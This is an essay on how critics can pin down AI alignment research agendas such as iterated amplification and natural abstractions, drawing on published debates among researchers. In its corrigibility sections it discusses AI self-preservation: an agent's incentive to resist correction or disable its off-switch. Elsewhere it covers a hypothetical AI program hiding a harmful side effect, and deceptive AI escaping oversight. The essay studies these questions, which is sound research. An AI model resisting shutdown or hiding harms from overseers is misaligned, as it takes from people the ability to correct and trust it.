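# AI alignment agendas without a canonical statement: how critics can know what is being claimed

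## What is an alignment agenda, and what would count as its canonical statement?

AI alignment is the problem of building AI systems that try to do what people want them to do. Paul Christiano (2018), in *Clarifying “AI Alignment”*, compares an aligned AI to a human assistant who is doing their best. If the assistant buys apples because they think the boss likes them, but the boss prefers oranges, the assistant has made a mistake but is still aligned, because the definition covers motives, not knowledge or skill. On the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano called this property "intent alignment". Other people use the word more widely. Nate Soares and Benya Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, call a smarter-than-human system aligned when it reliably pursues beneficial goals, so a system that tried to do this but kept failing would presumably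 not qualify.

An alignment agenda is a research programme that aims to help make AI systems do what people intend. It has a goal (some property its proponents want an AI to have), assumptions about what advanced AI will be like, a line of work, and a reason to expect the work to help. The reason is easy to leave out. The index page *Research Agendas* on LessWrong, a forum where much of this research appears, defines an agenda by the areas people are working on or would like others to work on, which covers little beyond the line of work. The reason matters because a reader can find a set of mathematical problems interesting, and expect the researchers to solve them, but still doubt that the solutions would make any AI safer.

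Alignment agendas are published in many places. LessWrong and its sister site for researchers, the Alignment Forum, carry posts with long comment threads. Researchers put papers on arXiv, a preprint server, and sometimes take them to conferences. They also explain their agendas in talks and on podcasts, and companies and nonprofits use their own blogs. The LessWrong index alone lists more than a hundred posts, including a "v0.9", a "table of contents", several yearly updates and one called *Trying to understand John Wentworth's research agenda*. The annual *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) sorts about 800 links.

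### Three agendas

Highly reliable agent design (HRAD) is a research agenda from the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). It aims to design an agent that reliably pursues whatever objective it has. Soares and Fallenstein assume that good behaviour in tests is weak evidence about a system smarter than its makers, because search processes find solutions nobody thought of. In their example, a genetic algorithm tasked with making an oscillator instead turned the tracks on a circuit board into a makeshift radio that amplified signals from nearby computers. The work is theoretical and covers how an agent can model a world that contains it, how an ideal decision-maker would choose, how to reason about logical questions without time to work out every consequence, and how an agent can trust a successor smarter than itself. Soares and Fallenstein explain the value of this theory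 by comparison with chess. Searching the full tree of moves is impractical, but without the idea of the tree it would be hard to justify confidence in a chess program's shortcuts.

Iterated amplification (IDA), Christiano's agenda, starts from a weak AI that people trust. Several copies working together can do more than one copy alone, and a new AI learns to imitate what the group produces. The new AI then replaces the old one, and the cycle repeats. In *Preface to the sequence on iterated amplification*, Christiano (2018) presents this as a mathematical induction that begins with an aligned human. If a team of the smartest agents so far is always fit to oversee the training of a slightly smarter one, alignment should carry through to very capable systems, provided no step loses it.

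Natural abstractions is John Wentworth's agenda. In the AXRP episode *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, he splits the hypothesis behind it into three claims: that many kinds of mind converge on roughly the same high-level concepts, that these are mostly the concepts humans use, and that they mostly come from information that still matters far from its source. Wentworth's *The Plan − 2025 Update* gives a box of gas as an example. Collisions between molecules soon wipe out nearly everything an observer might have known about them, and only the energy, the number of particles and the volume remain useful for prediction, for humans and aliens alike. If the things people care about are like that too, researchers could find them inside a trained network and point the AI's own search at a good one. A commenter on the 2025 update doubts this because concepts such as "love" and "humor" may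 depend on having a human sort of mind.

### Corrigibility, in more than one sense

*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) calls an AI system corrigible if it cooperates when its makers step in to fix what they see as a mistake, even though a rational agent would normally have incentives to resist being corrected or switched off. Those incentives come from having a goal at all, since an agent usually can't achieve its goal after somebody switches it off. In MIRI's toy version of the problem, an agent must turn off when someone presses its shutdown button, and must have no incentive to prevent or cause the press.

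In *Corrigibility*, Christiano (2017) uses the term "in the broadest possible sense", which includes keeping people informed about the AI's behaviour, helping them work out whether they built the right AI, and leaving them in control of their resources. Christiano argues that this needs no special machinery, because an agent that acts on its overseer's short-term preferences will turn off if the overseer wants it off, and an agent that is already roughly corrigible will help people make it more so.

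These notions of corrigibility differ enough that even a good proof about shutdown buttons and utility functions might not refute Christiano's claim. He says that agents corrigible in his sense are generally an exception to the standard argument that agents protect their goals. A critic has to know which notion an agenda relies on, and needs a text to check to find out.

### Four tests

A canonical statement of an agenda is one identifiable text that is current, complete enough to criticise, and endorsed by people who can speak for the agenda.

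A text is identifiable if a critic can point to it and nobody can reply that the real agenda is somewhere else. An ambiguous name makes this harder. MIRI's *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014) announced a document called *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests*. In July 2016, MIRI added a note that the overview would appear in a book under a new "Agent Foundations" title, to help distinguish it from a second agenda MIRI planned to pursue in parallel, so "MIRI's agenda" could then mean either one.

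A text is current if it describes what the proponents think now. It is endorsed if someone with standing has said on the record that it represents the agenda fairly. "Complete enough to criticise" is the vaguest of the four criteria. A workable reading is that the text states the agenda's assumptions and the reason to expect success, in enough detail for a critic to say which step fails and for a proponent to recognise that step as their own. The criterion can't require the agenda to have solved its problem, since then there would be no need for an agenda.

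Wentworth's yearly plans show how a text can pass one test while doing worse on another. He opens the 2025 update with a quick outline and sends readers who want to argue to *The Plan − 2023 Version*. So the current text gives little of the argument, and the fuller text is two years older. The gap matters little here because Wentworth also says that the plan hasn't changed much.

### A paper and a sequence of posts

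Rubi Hudson's *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) treats corrigibility as a property of goals. A goal is corrigible if the agent's best actions in every situation would stay the same even if a proper signal from people to change the goal would fail in some situations, whichever situations those are. An agent with such a goal has nothing to gain by fighting the signal.

Hudson then gives a recipe for making goals corrigible. Let the agent refuse updates at no cost, score each action by what the old goal would have earned if the agent had refused, and add a small bonus δ for accepting:

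R(s, aᵢ) = Q(s, a₀) + δ·i

Here Q(s, a₀) is the value, under the old goal, of taking action a in situation s while refusing updates. The variable i is 1 if the agent accepts updates and 0 if it refuses them. The agent optimizes only this immediate score.

Suppose an agent gets 10 points for finishing a task, disabling its off-switch loses it 1 point, and people are about to press the switch. Under the old goal, the agent gets 10 by ignoring the switch, 9 by disabling it and 0 by obeying. With a bonus of 0.1, it gets 10.1 by obeying, 10 by ignoring the switch and at most 9.1 by disabling it. Obeying now scores highest, and the agent works on the task as before until somebody stops it.

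A critic knows exactly what to challenge here. The theorem covers only goals that don't value blocking updates for its own sake. The promise of no lost performance depends on a condition about how the world responds to agents with different goals. Hudson also concedes in a footnote that the recipe doesn't strictly discourage blocking updates when the agent loses nothing by it, so somebody has to build the update channel so that the agent loses a lot by tampering.

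*Corrigibility Transformation* passes all four tests. It is easy to identify, and Hudson's name on it shows that Hudson endorses it. Checking that it is current takes slightly more care, because there is more than one version. The preprint of October 2025 reports experiments in gridworlds, which are simple simulated worlds made of squares. The abstract on the website of ICML, a machine-learning conference, adds experiments on language models and a claim about overriding the agent in the middle of an action. But both versions have the same title and the preprint has a version number, so a reader can compare them in a few minutes.

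A canonical statement of iterated amplification is harder to identify. *Iterated Amplification* (Christiano, 2018) collects a preface and 22 posts in five parts on the Alignment Forum. Ajeya Cotra wrote one of the posts and Andreas Stuhlmüller wrote another. Some posts are older than the collection, including the one on corrigibility, which dates from June 2017.

The *Iterated Amplification* sequence was a real attempt at a single text, and readers can mostly identify it as the agenda's statement. However, a second page with the same title still announces an "upcoming" sequence, and a reader noticed that the overview on LessWrong left out the last two posts. The agenda's originator chose the posts, so the sequence also had the originator's endorsement, at least in 2018.

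Whether the sequence is complete enough to criticise is more debatable, and it seems to pass this test only in part. Christiano calls amplification a research program "rather than a worked out solution", and the fourth part covers the black boxes that still have to be filled, which gives critics something specific to criticise. But four posts in the central part describe variants of the same idea, and Christiano recommends that readers concentrate on whichever they find clearest, so two critics who follow that advice can end up criticising different schemes. Christiano also thinks that the intuitions in the second part may matter more than the scheme, but says that they are considerably more informal.

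The sequence fails the requirement of being current. A reader who had come to it through an FAQ found a March 2021 article in which Christiano seemed to have moved on to imitative generalization, and asked under the preface, *Is Iterated Amplification still a current alignment paradigm that's being pursued?* Christiano replied that amplification was still a plausible way to train superhuman systems, but that the resulting models' capabilities would be limited. Amplification breaks a question into a tree of smaller ones, and it now looked as if the models' own ability limited the size of that tree. Christiano had discussed some of these issues before 2018, when it wasn't clear whether they called for a tweak or a fundamental change. He described the newer method as "pretty contiguous" with the old one and said the work had moved to the hardest cases for such methods.

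That is a substantial update, but it was made in a comment. A critic who read the preface and all 22 posts without reading the comments would miss it.

The comparison is unfair to Christiano in one way, because a theorem is much easier to state completely than a bet on how to make future AI systems safe. Nobody should expect an agenda to look like Hudson's paper. But this excuses only Christiano's half pass on completeness, since he could have put the 2021 update at the top of the preface without proving anything.

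### Scattered, unpublished, or not yet in words

Sometimes the whole agenda is public but scattered across too many places. The EA Forum's page on Christiano lists two 2018 compilations by Issa Rice, one for Christiano's discussions with Wei Dai and one for those with Eliezer Yudkowsky, as well as a reading list by Richard Ngo and an account of iterated amplification by Chi Nguyen. The remedy is editing, which takes time and judgement, but outsiders can do much of it, as these people did.

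In other cases the proponents know something they haven't published. It can be as minor as a name. In a comment on the *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2024* (2024), a researcher listed under "Altair agent foundations" mentioned that the current name was "Dovetail research", which was "not publicly written anywhere yet". It can also be the substance of the agenda, as when Christiano told the reader in the comments that the work on the hardest cases was something "we'll be writing about soon". Outsiders can't supply this information by editing what is already public, so someone who knows it has to publish it or at least answer questions.

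Agendas also depend partly on ideas that nobody has yet put into words. Wentworth told AXRP that researchers don't have the right language for modularity, the tendency of evolved and trained systems to fall into fairly separate parts. They have formulas that measure something like it, and the measurements roughly fit people's intuitions, but Wentworth expects that a theorem about the wrong concept will need to assume a lot and won't prove much. Similarly, after arguing in a post that corrigibility keeps an AI's values from drifting during amplification, Christiano adds that the argument is "still not quite right and not at all formal", and hopes that it is getting closer to "my real reasons for optimism".

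Releasing every private document wouldn't fix this, because the missing part hasn't been written down. Putting it into words takes more research, or long conversations in which the proponent tries out different wordings. A tidy summary may even make things worse by replacing the proponent's hunch with a precise claim, so that critics refute the claim instead of the hunch.

Iterated amplification has suffered from all three conditions at once, which is probably common. This is awkward for critics because they can't distinguish unpublished ideas from unformed ones from the outside. A critic who asks for the missing details and gets nothing can't tell whether the proponent is busy, is holding something back, or doesn't yet know how to explain them.

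## What happens when critics have to assemble the agenda themselves?

If an agenda has no canonical statement, a critic must first assemble one, usually from blog posts, comments and remembered conversations. The proponent can then reply that the critic assembled it wrongly. Eliezer Yudkowsky (in 2018) and Nate Soares (in 2022), both of MIRI, published critiques built this way. Proponents replied publicly to both, so anyone can see which descriptions they disputed and how much the disputes mattered.

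### Yudkowsky's free variables

Yudkowsky wrote his critique of iterated amplification in March 2018, before Christiano had collected his posts into a sequence. He worked from a few of those posts and several long conversations with Christiano, and published the critique with Christiano's replies inserted between the paragraphs.

Yudkowsky warns at the start that he doesn't claim to pass Christiano's "ideological Turing test", which would mean stating Christiano's view well enough for Christiano to accept it as his own. He may therefore be criticising a "potentially straw misunderstanding". His main complaint is that he sees "a lot of free variables" in what Christiano might have in mind. When he raises an objection, Christiano's answer resolves it but seems to make another difficulty worse. Yudkowsky can't find a way of setting all the variables together that makes the scheme work.

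One of these variables is how long the imitated people get to think. In the version Yudkowsky had heard, each one works for a day. He asks how agents who start the day knowing arithmetic, and can learn algebra by the evening, could together invent Hessian-free optimization, a method for training neural networks that nobody can really use without understanding calculus. The group might manage it by blindly following some larger procedure. But then no member would understand what the group was doing, and Yudkowsky doesn't see how the members' good intentions could steer it, just as a program doesn't become good because good people each operate one small part of the computer running it.

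The worry is much smaller if the AI imitates long-lived people. Yudkowsky says he would expect nice things from a civilization of long-lived Paul Christianos. But Christiano had told him that the people could work for only a day, because nobody could collect enough training examples of people working for a month. The scheme therefore can't meet both objections, since answering the one about understanding requires a long working life and answering the one about data requires a short one.

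In his written reply, Christiano sticks with the short working life. He thinks that even people with little time would eventually converge on good enough answers. He also denies that his argument was ever "aligned parts make an aligned whole". He says misalignment comes from particular optimization pressures, and the plan is to start with weak agents that lack those pressures and combine them without introducing any. He suggests settling the disagreement with experiments on simple tasks where he and Yudkowsky expect different results. But he, too, is guessing at the other's position, and isn't sure he understands it well enough to know which tasks Yudkowsky would consider hard.

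### How exact does the imitation have to be?

The exchange about imitation shows most clearly how a reply can change the version under discussion.

Yudkowsky finds exact imitation the most interesting part of the agenda. An AI that perfectly copies a trustworthy person's behaviour is as trustworthy as that person. Ordinary training offers no such assurance. Suppose someone trains an AI to write programs that solve a Rubik's Cube. Checking that a program solves the cube is easy, but checking that it does nothing else is much harder. Yudkowsky imagines a program that also uses the computer's memory to send out mobile-phone signals. A perfect copy of an honest programmer would never write such a program, because the programmer wouldn't.

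Copying someone perfectly is harder than outperforming them. Yudkowsky thinks it would be easier to build a Go program that beats the master Shuusaku than one whose games a scholar couldn't tell from Shuusaku's. By the same logic, an AI that could copy a person exactly would probably be much smarter than that person. So the project would need to control a superintelligence before it could take its first step.

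Perhaps the copy can be inexact. Christiano seemed to accept this in earlier conversations, when Yudkowsky pointed out how many resources a perfect copy would take. But the copy's safety then depends on how it differs from the original. Yudkowsky would be fairly comfortable with a copy that was exactly like Christiano but five IQ points dumber. He would not be reassured by one that merely fooled human judges, because it could still do any harm that they can't detect.

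Christiano agrees with almost all of this. He says perfect imitation would get around the Rubik's Cube problem, but he doesn't find it plausible and his approach doesn't rely on it. He relies instead on "informed oversight" and "reliability". Informed oversight means giving a smarter overseer enough access to the weaker AI's internal workings to notice when an action has a hidden bad effect. For reliability, researchers find the situations in which the AI would behave badly, or show that there aren't any. The copies can then be poor. They would "mess up all over the place", but the aim is to set things up so that being dumber doesn't make them misaligned.

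Yudkowsky attacked a version in which safety comes from the quality of the copy, while Christiano defends one in which it comes from the overseer and the reliability methods. Yudkowsky's dilemma about exact and inexact copies is a good argument against the first version but mostly doesn't apply to the second. One of his other points does apply to Christiano's version. He asks why researchers who have a way to trust a powerful AI to do the imitating wouldn't use it to align a powerful AI directly.

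Christiano also says that he would be largely convinced he was doomed if someone convinced him that either informed oversight or reliability was impossible. This is a very clear target for a critic, but Yudkowsky got it only after he had finished writing.

The longest calculation in Yudkowsky's critique concerned an idea that Christiano had largely given up. Yudkowsky remembered a scheme in which researchers train a million different predictors, so that at least one is honest, and test them against real people wherever they disagree. He estimated that eliminating the dishonest ones would take about 14 million samples, each requiring a day of someone's thinking, and that the scheme would run a million times slower than a competitor's AI. Christiano replied that this was one of three techniques he had once listed when Yudkowsky asked how anyone could solve the problem. He had since become pessimistic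 about it and now had more hope for verification and transparency. He thought the estimate of samples was much too high, but agreed that a millionfold slowdown would be fatal. He considered even a tenfold slowdown "almost totally doomed", while Yudkowsky had been willing to allow about twentyfold.

Overall, Christiano largely agreed with Yudkowsky's account of the problems, "though not his account of my current beliefs", a distinction that critics easily miss.

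### Sixteen versions

Some invented arithmetic shows why free variables make criticism so laborious. Suppose a scheme like Christiano's leaves four choices open, with two options each:

- The AI imitates people almost exactly, or only loosely.
- There is separate oversight of the AI's reasoning, or there isn't.
- The imitated people think for a day, or for much longer.
- The examples come from a hundred trusted people, or from a million.

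That makes 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 versions. A critic who wants to show that the scheme fails has to rule out all of them. The proponent only needs one that survives every objection. Four objections, loosely based on Yudkowsky's, would do it if they all held:

| Objection | Versions ruled out | Versions left |
|---|---|---|
| Near-exact imitation needs an AI that is already dangerous | 8 | 8 |
| Loose imitation without oversight gives no protection against hidden harms | 4 | 4 |
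| People who think for only a day can't build up to advanced ideas | 2 | 2 |
| Nobody can collect enough examples of people thinking for much longer | 2 | 0 |

If the objection about collecting examples is wrong, two versions of the scheme survive, and a critic who announced that the scheme fails has made a mistake. But suppose all four objections are right, and a proponent answers them one at a time in conversation. When a critic says that a day is too short, the proponent might reply that the people could think for longer. When a critic says a week later that nobody can collect the examples for longer periods, the proponent might reply that a day will do. Each reply answers the objection it was given for, but no version survives both objections. Yudkowsky was worried about this, and it can happen without the proponent noticing.

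The arithmetic also shows how a proponent can sincerely feel misread by a careful critic. A critic who has never heard of the oversight option sees three choices and eight versions, and the top two objections in the table rule out all eight. When the proponent mentions oversight, it adds eight more versions, four of which survive those two objections. The critic reasoned correctly from an incomplete list of choices, which is roughly what happened with imitation.

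In real agendas, the choices have more than two options and affect each other, and some versions are much more plausible than others. A critic also doesn't need a separate argument for each version. The objection to near-exact imitation rules out eight of the sixteen at once, and an objection to something every version needs would rule out all of them. Christiano says repeatedly that everything in his approach depends on amplification working and on the induction from weaker to stronger agents holding. A proof that nobody can combine weak agents into a strong one without adding dangerous optimization would therefore defeat the whole approach, whatever his other choices.

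### When the complaint is fair

Critics can fairly object that nobody has shown a consistent setting for a scheme if its proponent claims that it works and has had a reasonable chance to name the settings. The objection is especially strong if the critic can point to two of the proponent's own answers that require different settings, since the critic then doesn't have to guess what the proponent believes. Yudkowsky can only partly do this. He can point to a tension between long-lived and short-lived people, but Christiano's reply picks one of them. A reader can still doubt that a day is long enough.

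If the critic hasn't asked, or is relying on an old conversation that may be out of date, the complaint shows only the critic's ignorance. The critic also overreaches by going from "I can't see a version that works" to "there isn't one". Yudkowsky does this near the end, when he says that his objections seem to add up to amplification being "fundamentally just not a way" to get an aligned and powerful AI unless you already have an aligned superintelligence. This claim covers every version, including those he hadn't heard of, but many of his arguments apply only to particular ones.

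How much the complaint matters also depends on what the proponent is claiming. Christiano answered that nobody claimed to have solved alignment, and that the question was which directions were most promising. Yudkowsky largely accepted this standard. He couldn't name a MIRI paper that would align an advanced AI either, thought it odd to expect one, and recommended giving Christiano as much money as he could use. The lack of a consistent setting is a serious problem for someone who wants to build the system next year, but it matters much less when deciding whether to fund the research.

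### Progress by veto

Later in 2018, Yudkowsky and Christiano argued again in the comments under an FAQ about the agenda. Yudkowsky didn't want to spend a lot of effort until he knew whether Christiano accepted the FAQ, or at least Yudkowsky's guess about where they disagreed. He still gave a long list of objections. One was that if people could inspect each step of an AI's thinking and confirm that the steps add up to something intelligent and aligned, they would have already solved alignment and could build an aligned AI directly. Christiano answered that such an AI might be far too inefficient, and also that Yudkowsky was responding to "a misreading of my proposal".

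A reader who had followed the exchange saw some progress, "mostly from Paul vetoing Eliezer's interpretations", but expected it to be slow because there are many more wrong interpretations than right ones. If the critic describes one of the sixteen versions at a time and the proponent only says "no, not that", the critic will need roughly 8.5 guesses on average to hit the right one. Asking about each choice separately takes four questions.

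The same reader wondered why the two men hadn't just met for a weekend. Someone else pointed out that a private meeting might be more efficient but nobody else could follow it, while the public argument had taught onlookers something about both men's views. The two could have had both advantages by meeting in private and then publishing a list of what they had settled.

People who didn't object to the agenda also had trouble working out what it covered. Researchers at DeepMind had developed recursive reward modeling, in which trained AIs help people judge the work of further AIs. When someone asked how this related to Christiano's agenda, one of the researchers replied, "I'm not entirely sure," even though the team had consulted Christiano while writing its paper. As far as the researcher understood, amplification covered debate (a method in which AIs argue in front of a human judge), the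 Go program AlphaGo and several other things, and it wasn't obvious what it didn't cover.

Christiano answered that iterated amplification is "a very general framework". It needs some procedure for making an agent more capable and some procedure for training a fast agent from a strong expert, but it doesn't specify either. Recursive reward modeling fits, debate on the face of it doesn't, and the framework doesn't require a human. He had introduced the idea mostly as a tool for analysis, so he left some of Yudkowsky's free variables open on purpose. A critic can fairly complain that such a general framework gives little evidence about whether any particular system would be safe. But refuting one choice of procedures doesn't refute the framework, and a successful defense of the framework still leaves open whether anyone has found good procedures to use in it.

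### Soares and the imaginary proponents

Soares's *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge* (July 2022) covers more than ten plans in a single post. He asks whether each plan tackles what he calls the "sharp left turn", a point at which an AI's abilities suddenly start to work far outside its training while its alignment doesn't keep up. He concludes that most don't.

Much of the post consists of ten short dialogues between "Nate" and imaginary proponents. Soares says that these speakers aren't the real people and that he is probably misunderstanding their proposals in important ways, and he apologizes if he has misrepresented anyone.

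Some of the speakers aren't based on a text that readers can look up. Evan Hubinger's plan comes from "a recent personal conversation", and Vivek Hebbar's from the last time he and Soares spoke in person. Another plan comes from someone whose name Soares had forgotten. Richard Ngo and Rohin Shah share one speaker, whom Soares calls "a fairly straw version" of a person with intuitions like theirs. Soares has an imaginary Ryan Greenblatt explain eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), the attempt by Christiano's Alignment Research Center to get an AI to report what it knows, because Christiano was on vacation the last time Soares tried to understand ELK.

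Soares explains in two footnotes why he didn't check more of this. Showing a few of the dialogues to the people concerned had delayed the post, and he had other posts waiting, so he skipped most of the rest. He describes one exception in detail, Stuart Armstrong's work on concept extrapolation, which is about getting an AI to extend its goals sensibly to new situations. Soares couldn't work out Armstrong's views from his published writing, so he sent the section to Armstrong and his colleague Rebecca Gorman. They asked him to use their own words instead of his paraphrases. He did, and took the resulting delay as evidence that doing the same for everyone wouldn't be worth the time. He hoped the comments would correct any mistakes.

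### Who accepted the description?

Shah mostly accepted the portrayal of his view in Soares's post. He said he doesn't usually focus on the sharp left turn because he considers it unlikely, and where the imaginary Nate complains that the plan doesn't engage with it, Shah commented, "Yup, agreed." He praised one of the imaginary speaker's arguments as a good description of his own view. But he replaced the speaker's plan, which was to train the AI while being aware of the risks "and hope for the best". In his version, researchers strengthen their oversight as much as they can, so that it catches problems in both the AI's results and its reasoning. Ngo agreed with a lot of the post and gave Soares's view a probability of perhaps 20%. His main correction was that he could see why Soares was worried, but not why he was so confident.

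Wentworth disputed a factual claim about how he spent his time. The imaginary John says he now works mostly on describing human values, and only occasionally on the natural abstractions research that Soares admires. Wentworth replied that he had never spent much time describing human values, and that it was "just a thing which came up in conversation with Eliezer that one time". He said he was spending most of his time on how abstractions come to be represented inside minds and machines, and how those representations match structures in the world.

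This mistake affects the post's conclusion. In a footnote, Soares counts about three MIRI-supported approaches that attack part of the hard problem, one or two others that might, two that could give small safety boosts, and at least nine that assume the problem away or try to avoid it. Natural abstractions is the main approach that might attack part of the problem, and he rates it lower because nobody is spending much time on it. If Wentworth was spending most of his time on it, the field looked slightly less bleak than Soares said.

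Contributors to *Truthful AI*, a paper about making AI systems truthful, complained that Soares had got their aim wrong. Owen Cotton-Barratt replied the next day on the EA Forum copy of *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge* that the paper wasn't trying to solve the hard part of alignment. He hoped that norms of truthfulness would leave society better placed to deal with such problems, and that the topic would attract talented people who wouldn't otherwise work on anything related. He accepted that Soares could criticise him for choosing not to work on the hard part, but not "the charge of missing the point". The main author of the paper's appendix on alignment made the same objection on LessWrong.

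Soares's reading did have some basis in the text, though. The appendix author quoted a passage from the paper saying that truthfulness at scale would be significant progress on alignment and "might provide a solution outright". The passage also says the work will run into many of the difficulties alignment researchers have already identified. A critic who had quoted both parts could have asked how much weight the authors put on the hopeful one, and Cotton-Barratt's answer suggests they put very little on it.

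The people working on ELK didn't quite agree on how it related to the sharp left turn. One researcher told Soares that his description of ELK wasn't very accurate, because they explicitly don't expect to find out whether an AI is deceptive by asking it. The AI might not know. This researcher also thought ELK wasn't meant to address the sharp left turn. A reply, apparently from someone else on the project, said the sharp left turn was relevant because it might stop the system from answering honestly on questions that humans can't check. If Soares had consulted only one proponent, he would have heard only one of these answers.

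Armstrong's case shows that consulting a researcher doesn't guarantee an accurate summary. He had seen the section and it contained his own words, but he still apologised for having "again failed to communicate" what his group was doing. Soares had taken the main idea to be that an AI should ask people for labels when its data are ambiguous. Armstrong called this a minor aspect that he had repeatedly tried to play down. The main idea was to get the AI to generate several candidate versions of its goal, including some that humans would survive, and then to choose among them. Quoting Armstrong still helped, because his emails mention the multiple candidates. A reader can compare his words with Soares's summary and see what the summary dropped, which isn't possible for the conversation with Hebbar.

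Other people objected on behalf of proponents who didn't reply themselves. One commenter accused MIRI's circle of habitually misrepresenting Eric Drexler, who proposes splitting AI into many limited services. The Truthful AI appendix's author thought Hubinger's remark was about getting a solution adopted once somebody had found it, and said that critics of Hubinger's ideas for building aligned AI should look at his published list of proposals. These objections are reasons to check, but they're weaker evidence than a correction from Drexler or Hubinger would be.

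### What the replies changed

The comments did clarify some things. Christiano wrote a long response arguing that the critic's objection was unclear too. He thought he probably understood Soares's and Yudkowsky's position better than almost anyone outside MIRI, and he still couldn't tell exactly what the sharp left turn was supposed to break. So he described four ways an AI might gain abilities outside ordinary training, such as by running its own internal search or inventing new algorithms, and explained why none of them seemed fatal to his approach. Then he listed where Soares might disagree. Soares might think one of the four was worse than it looked, or have a fifth in mind. He might also expect trouble that nobody could yet describe concretely, or think the list of problems was too long to get through.

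Wentworth joined in with what he called an uncharitable summary of Christiano's method, that it assumes stating the problem concretely isn't the hard part. Christiano said this was a misunderstanding. By "concrete" he meant only that you can give examples of a difficulty and say which approaches it breaks and how, not that the difficulty has been "formalized". Wentworth replied that he basically accepted this. The misunderstanding took one exchange to clear up because Wentworth had labelled his summary as a summary and put it where Christiano would see it.

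The post itself changed less. In a copy from August 2026, Soares still describes the imaginary John as working mostly on human values, with no correction beside the description. He also still says in the footnote that nobody is spending much time on natural abstractions.

It's easy to miss corrections that appear only in the comments. A later reviewer of *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge* wrote that they would be embarrassed to publish criticism of imaginary paraphrases instead of quoting what researchers had published. The reviewer thought critics could reason carefully about an author's text even with a mistaken picture of the author, so they didn't have to pass an ideological Turing test. Someone else defended Soares, arguing that vetting every section of such a broad post would have been impractical, and asked whether anyone had felt misrepresented. This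 person had skimmed the comments, seen mostly arguments about substance, and given up fairly quickly. Wentworth's and Armstrong's corrections were both in that thread, and if someone looking for corrections missed them, most ordinary readers will too.

The defender still has a point about the drawbacks of requiring approval. If Soares had needed everyone's approval, he might have published much later or not at all, and then Shah wouldn't have written his one-sentence plan and Christiano wouldn't have written his list. Several commenters were glad that somebody had engaged with so many people's research at once. But a critic can consult people without waiting for their approval. Soares could have sent each researcher their own dialogue, given them a week to reply, and then published whatever the response. Wentworth could have corrected the claim about his work in a sentence.

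### What a critic can do

The easiest improvement is for critics to name and date the version they are criticizing. "Iterated amplification" is too broad a target for most objections. A critic could narrow it to "iterated amplification as Christiano described it to me in conversation in 2017", if that was when the conversation took place. Readers who see the date will know that the proponent may have moved on, as Christiano had from the million predictors. If there is a published text, critics should quote the sentence they are criticizing so that readers can judge the paraphrase.

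The critic should also state the settings that the objection assumes and make the objection conditional on them. Yudkowsky's point about imitation could have been roughly that if the AI copies people loosely, and nothing except the quality of the copy keeps it safe, then there is no protection against harms that people can't detect. He could have added that if something else is supposed to keep it safe, the objection doesn't apply, and the proponent should say what it is. Christiano could then have answered "informed oversight", and the objection would still have been true as stated.

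Yudkowsky does almost exactly this towards the end of his critique. He uses D for the amount of imperfection a scheme allows in its imitations, and lists what he would have to believe about D before he took a practical interest. AIs that can imitate people that closely must arrive before other AIs end the world. The imitations must keep the goodness of the people they copy, even when they copy whole groups of imitations. They must combine into something capable enough to matter, in a way that lets the goodness of the parts determine how the whole behaves. There must also be a practical way to trust the AIs that do the imitating. A proponent can choose a value of D and respond to each condition. The list is more useful than the pages of objections before it because it still applies if Yudkowsky has misunderstood what Christiano believes.

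When the settings are unknown, it's better to ask the proponent about them one at a time than to send a finished interpretation to approve or reject. A critic who can't get answers can criticize an assumption that every version shares, or just say that the settings are unknown. A statement like "I asked in March which of these you meant and haven't had an answer" is useful to readers, though it doesn't show that the agenda is wrong.

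Finally, critics should say what they checked and with whom. Soares admits that he consulted only a few people, but apart from Armstrong's section he doesn't say which dialogues they saw, so readers must treat the rest as equally doubtful. A line under each dialogue would have been enough, such as "Shah has read this", "from memory, not checked" or "sent to Wentworth, no reply yet". Critics should also date any correction they receive and put it next to the sentence it corrects.

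## Why do proponents leave so much unwritten, and can outsiders acquire it?

Asking a proponent what an agenda assumes only helps if the proponent can answer. Often an answer exists, but nobody has found the time to write it down. In harder cases, the proponent thinks it's too early to write the answer down, or that no text would convey it to someone who hasn't worked on the problem.

### Time, habit and private documents

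Proponents leave so much unwritten mostly for mundane reasons, such as that explaining old ideas takes time away from developing new ones. In *AMA*, an online question session from 2021, Christiano said he had a "big gap" between what he had written up and what he wanted to write up. The backlog included his updated view of how trained systems might generalize badly, and his best hopes of preventing it. He also said that more experimentally minded researchers tend to share intuitions about how much people can verify and how alien an AI's knowledge will be. These intuitions go with more optimism about such questions, but he didn't think anyone had written them up well.

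Chris Olah and Shan Carter (2017), in *Research Debt*, compare this kind of backlog to the shortcuts that programmers take and pay for later. What builds up is missing "interpretive labor", the energy that goes into explaining or understanding an idea. If N people want to understand something, the total cost is roughly

a + bN

where a is the effort of explaining it and b is the effort each reader has to make. Suppose, to invent some numbers, that 200 people want to understand an agenda, and that its rough posts cost each of them ten hours. If the proponent spends 60 hours on a better explanation and this cuts the reading to four hours, the readers save 1,200 hours between them. But the proponent is down 60 hours and has no new results to show for it.

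Olah and Carter don't put much weight on selfish motives, such as wanting your work to look difficult. In their experience, most good researchers don't find it worthwhile to divert energy from getting results to explaining them. Plenty of other people would like to do the explaining, but they can't easily make a career of it because their colleagues don't count it as research. Olah and Carter also say that one person often has a much more developed version of an idea than the one that is public, and that refining an idea enough to explain it well can take as much understanding as discovering it did.

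Views also change faster than texts, as readers of Christiano's sequence on iterated amplification found out. Forums make this worse. LessWrong's front page favours recent posts, so rewriting a three-year-old post reaches far fewer people than publishing a new one. The site's annual review does draw attention to older posts that have held up, but an author can do well in it without revising anything. Wentworth's work on natural abstractions accumulated in the usual way, through many posts that each added a small piece. Most of the theorems in them are informal, and a careless reader can easily mistake a conjecture for a proven result.

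Proponents also leave things unwritten because they write for whoever is arguing with them. In a series of long conversations about advanced AI in 2021, Ngo treated recursive self-improvement, in which an AI repeatedly makes itself smarter, as the centre of Yudkowsky's early views. Yudkowsky replied that he had only ever claimed it would take an already capable AI much further. He thought Ngo had mistaken it for his central point, when he had argued it at length because other people got stuck there. Yudkowsky objected again when Rohin Shah drafted a summary of the debate that referred to his "main argument". In Shah and Yudkowsky, the discussion that followed, he said he had customized these answers for Ngo's questions and would have emphasized different things in response to other questions. So even someone who reads everything a proponent has published may misjudge which parts matter most,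 because the longest arguments are about whatever the audience resisted.

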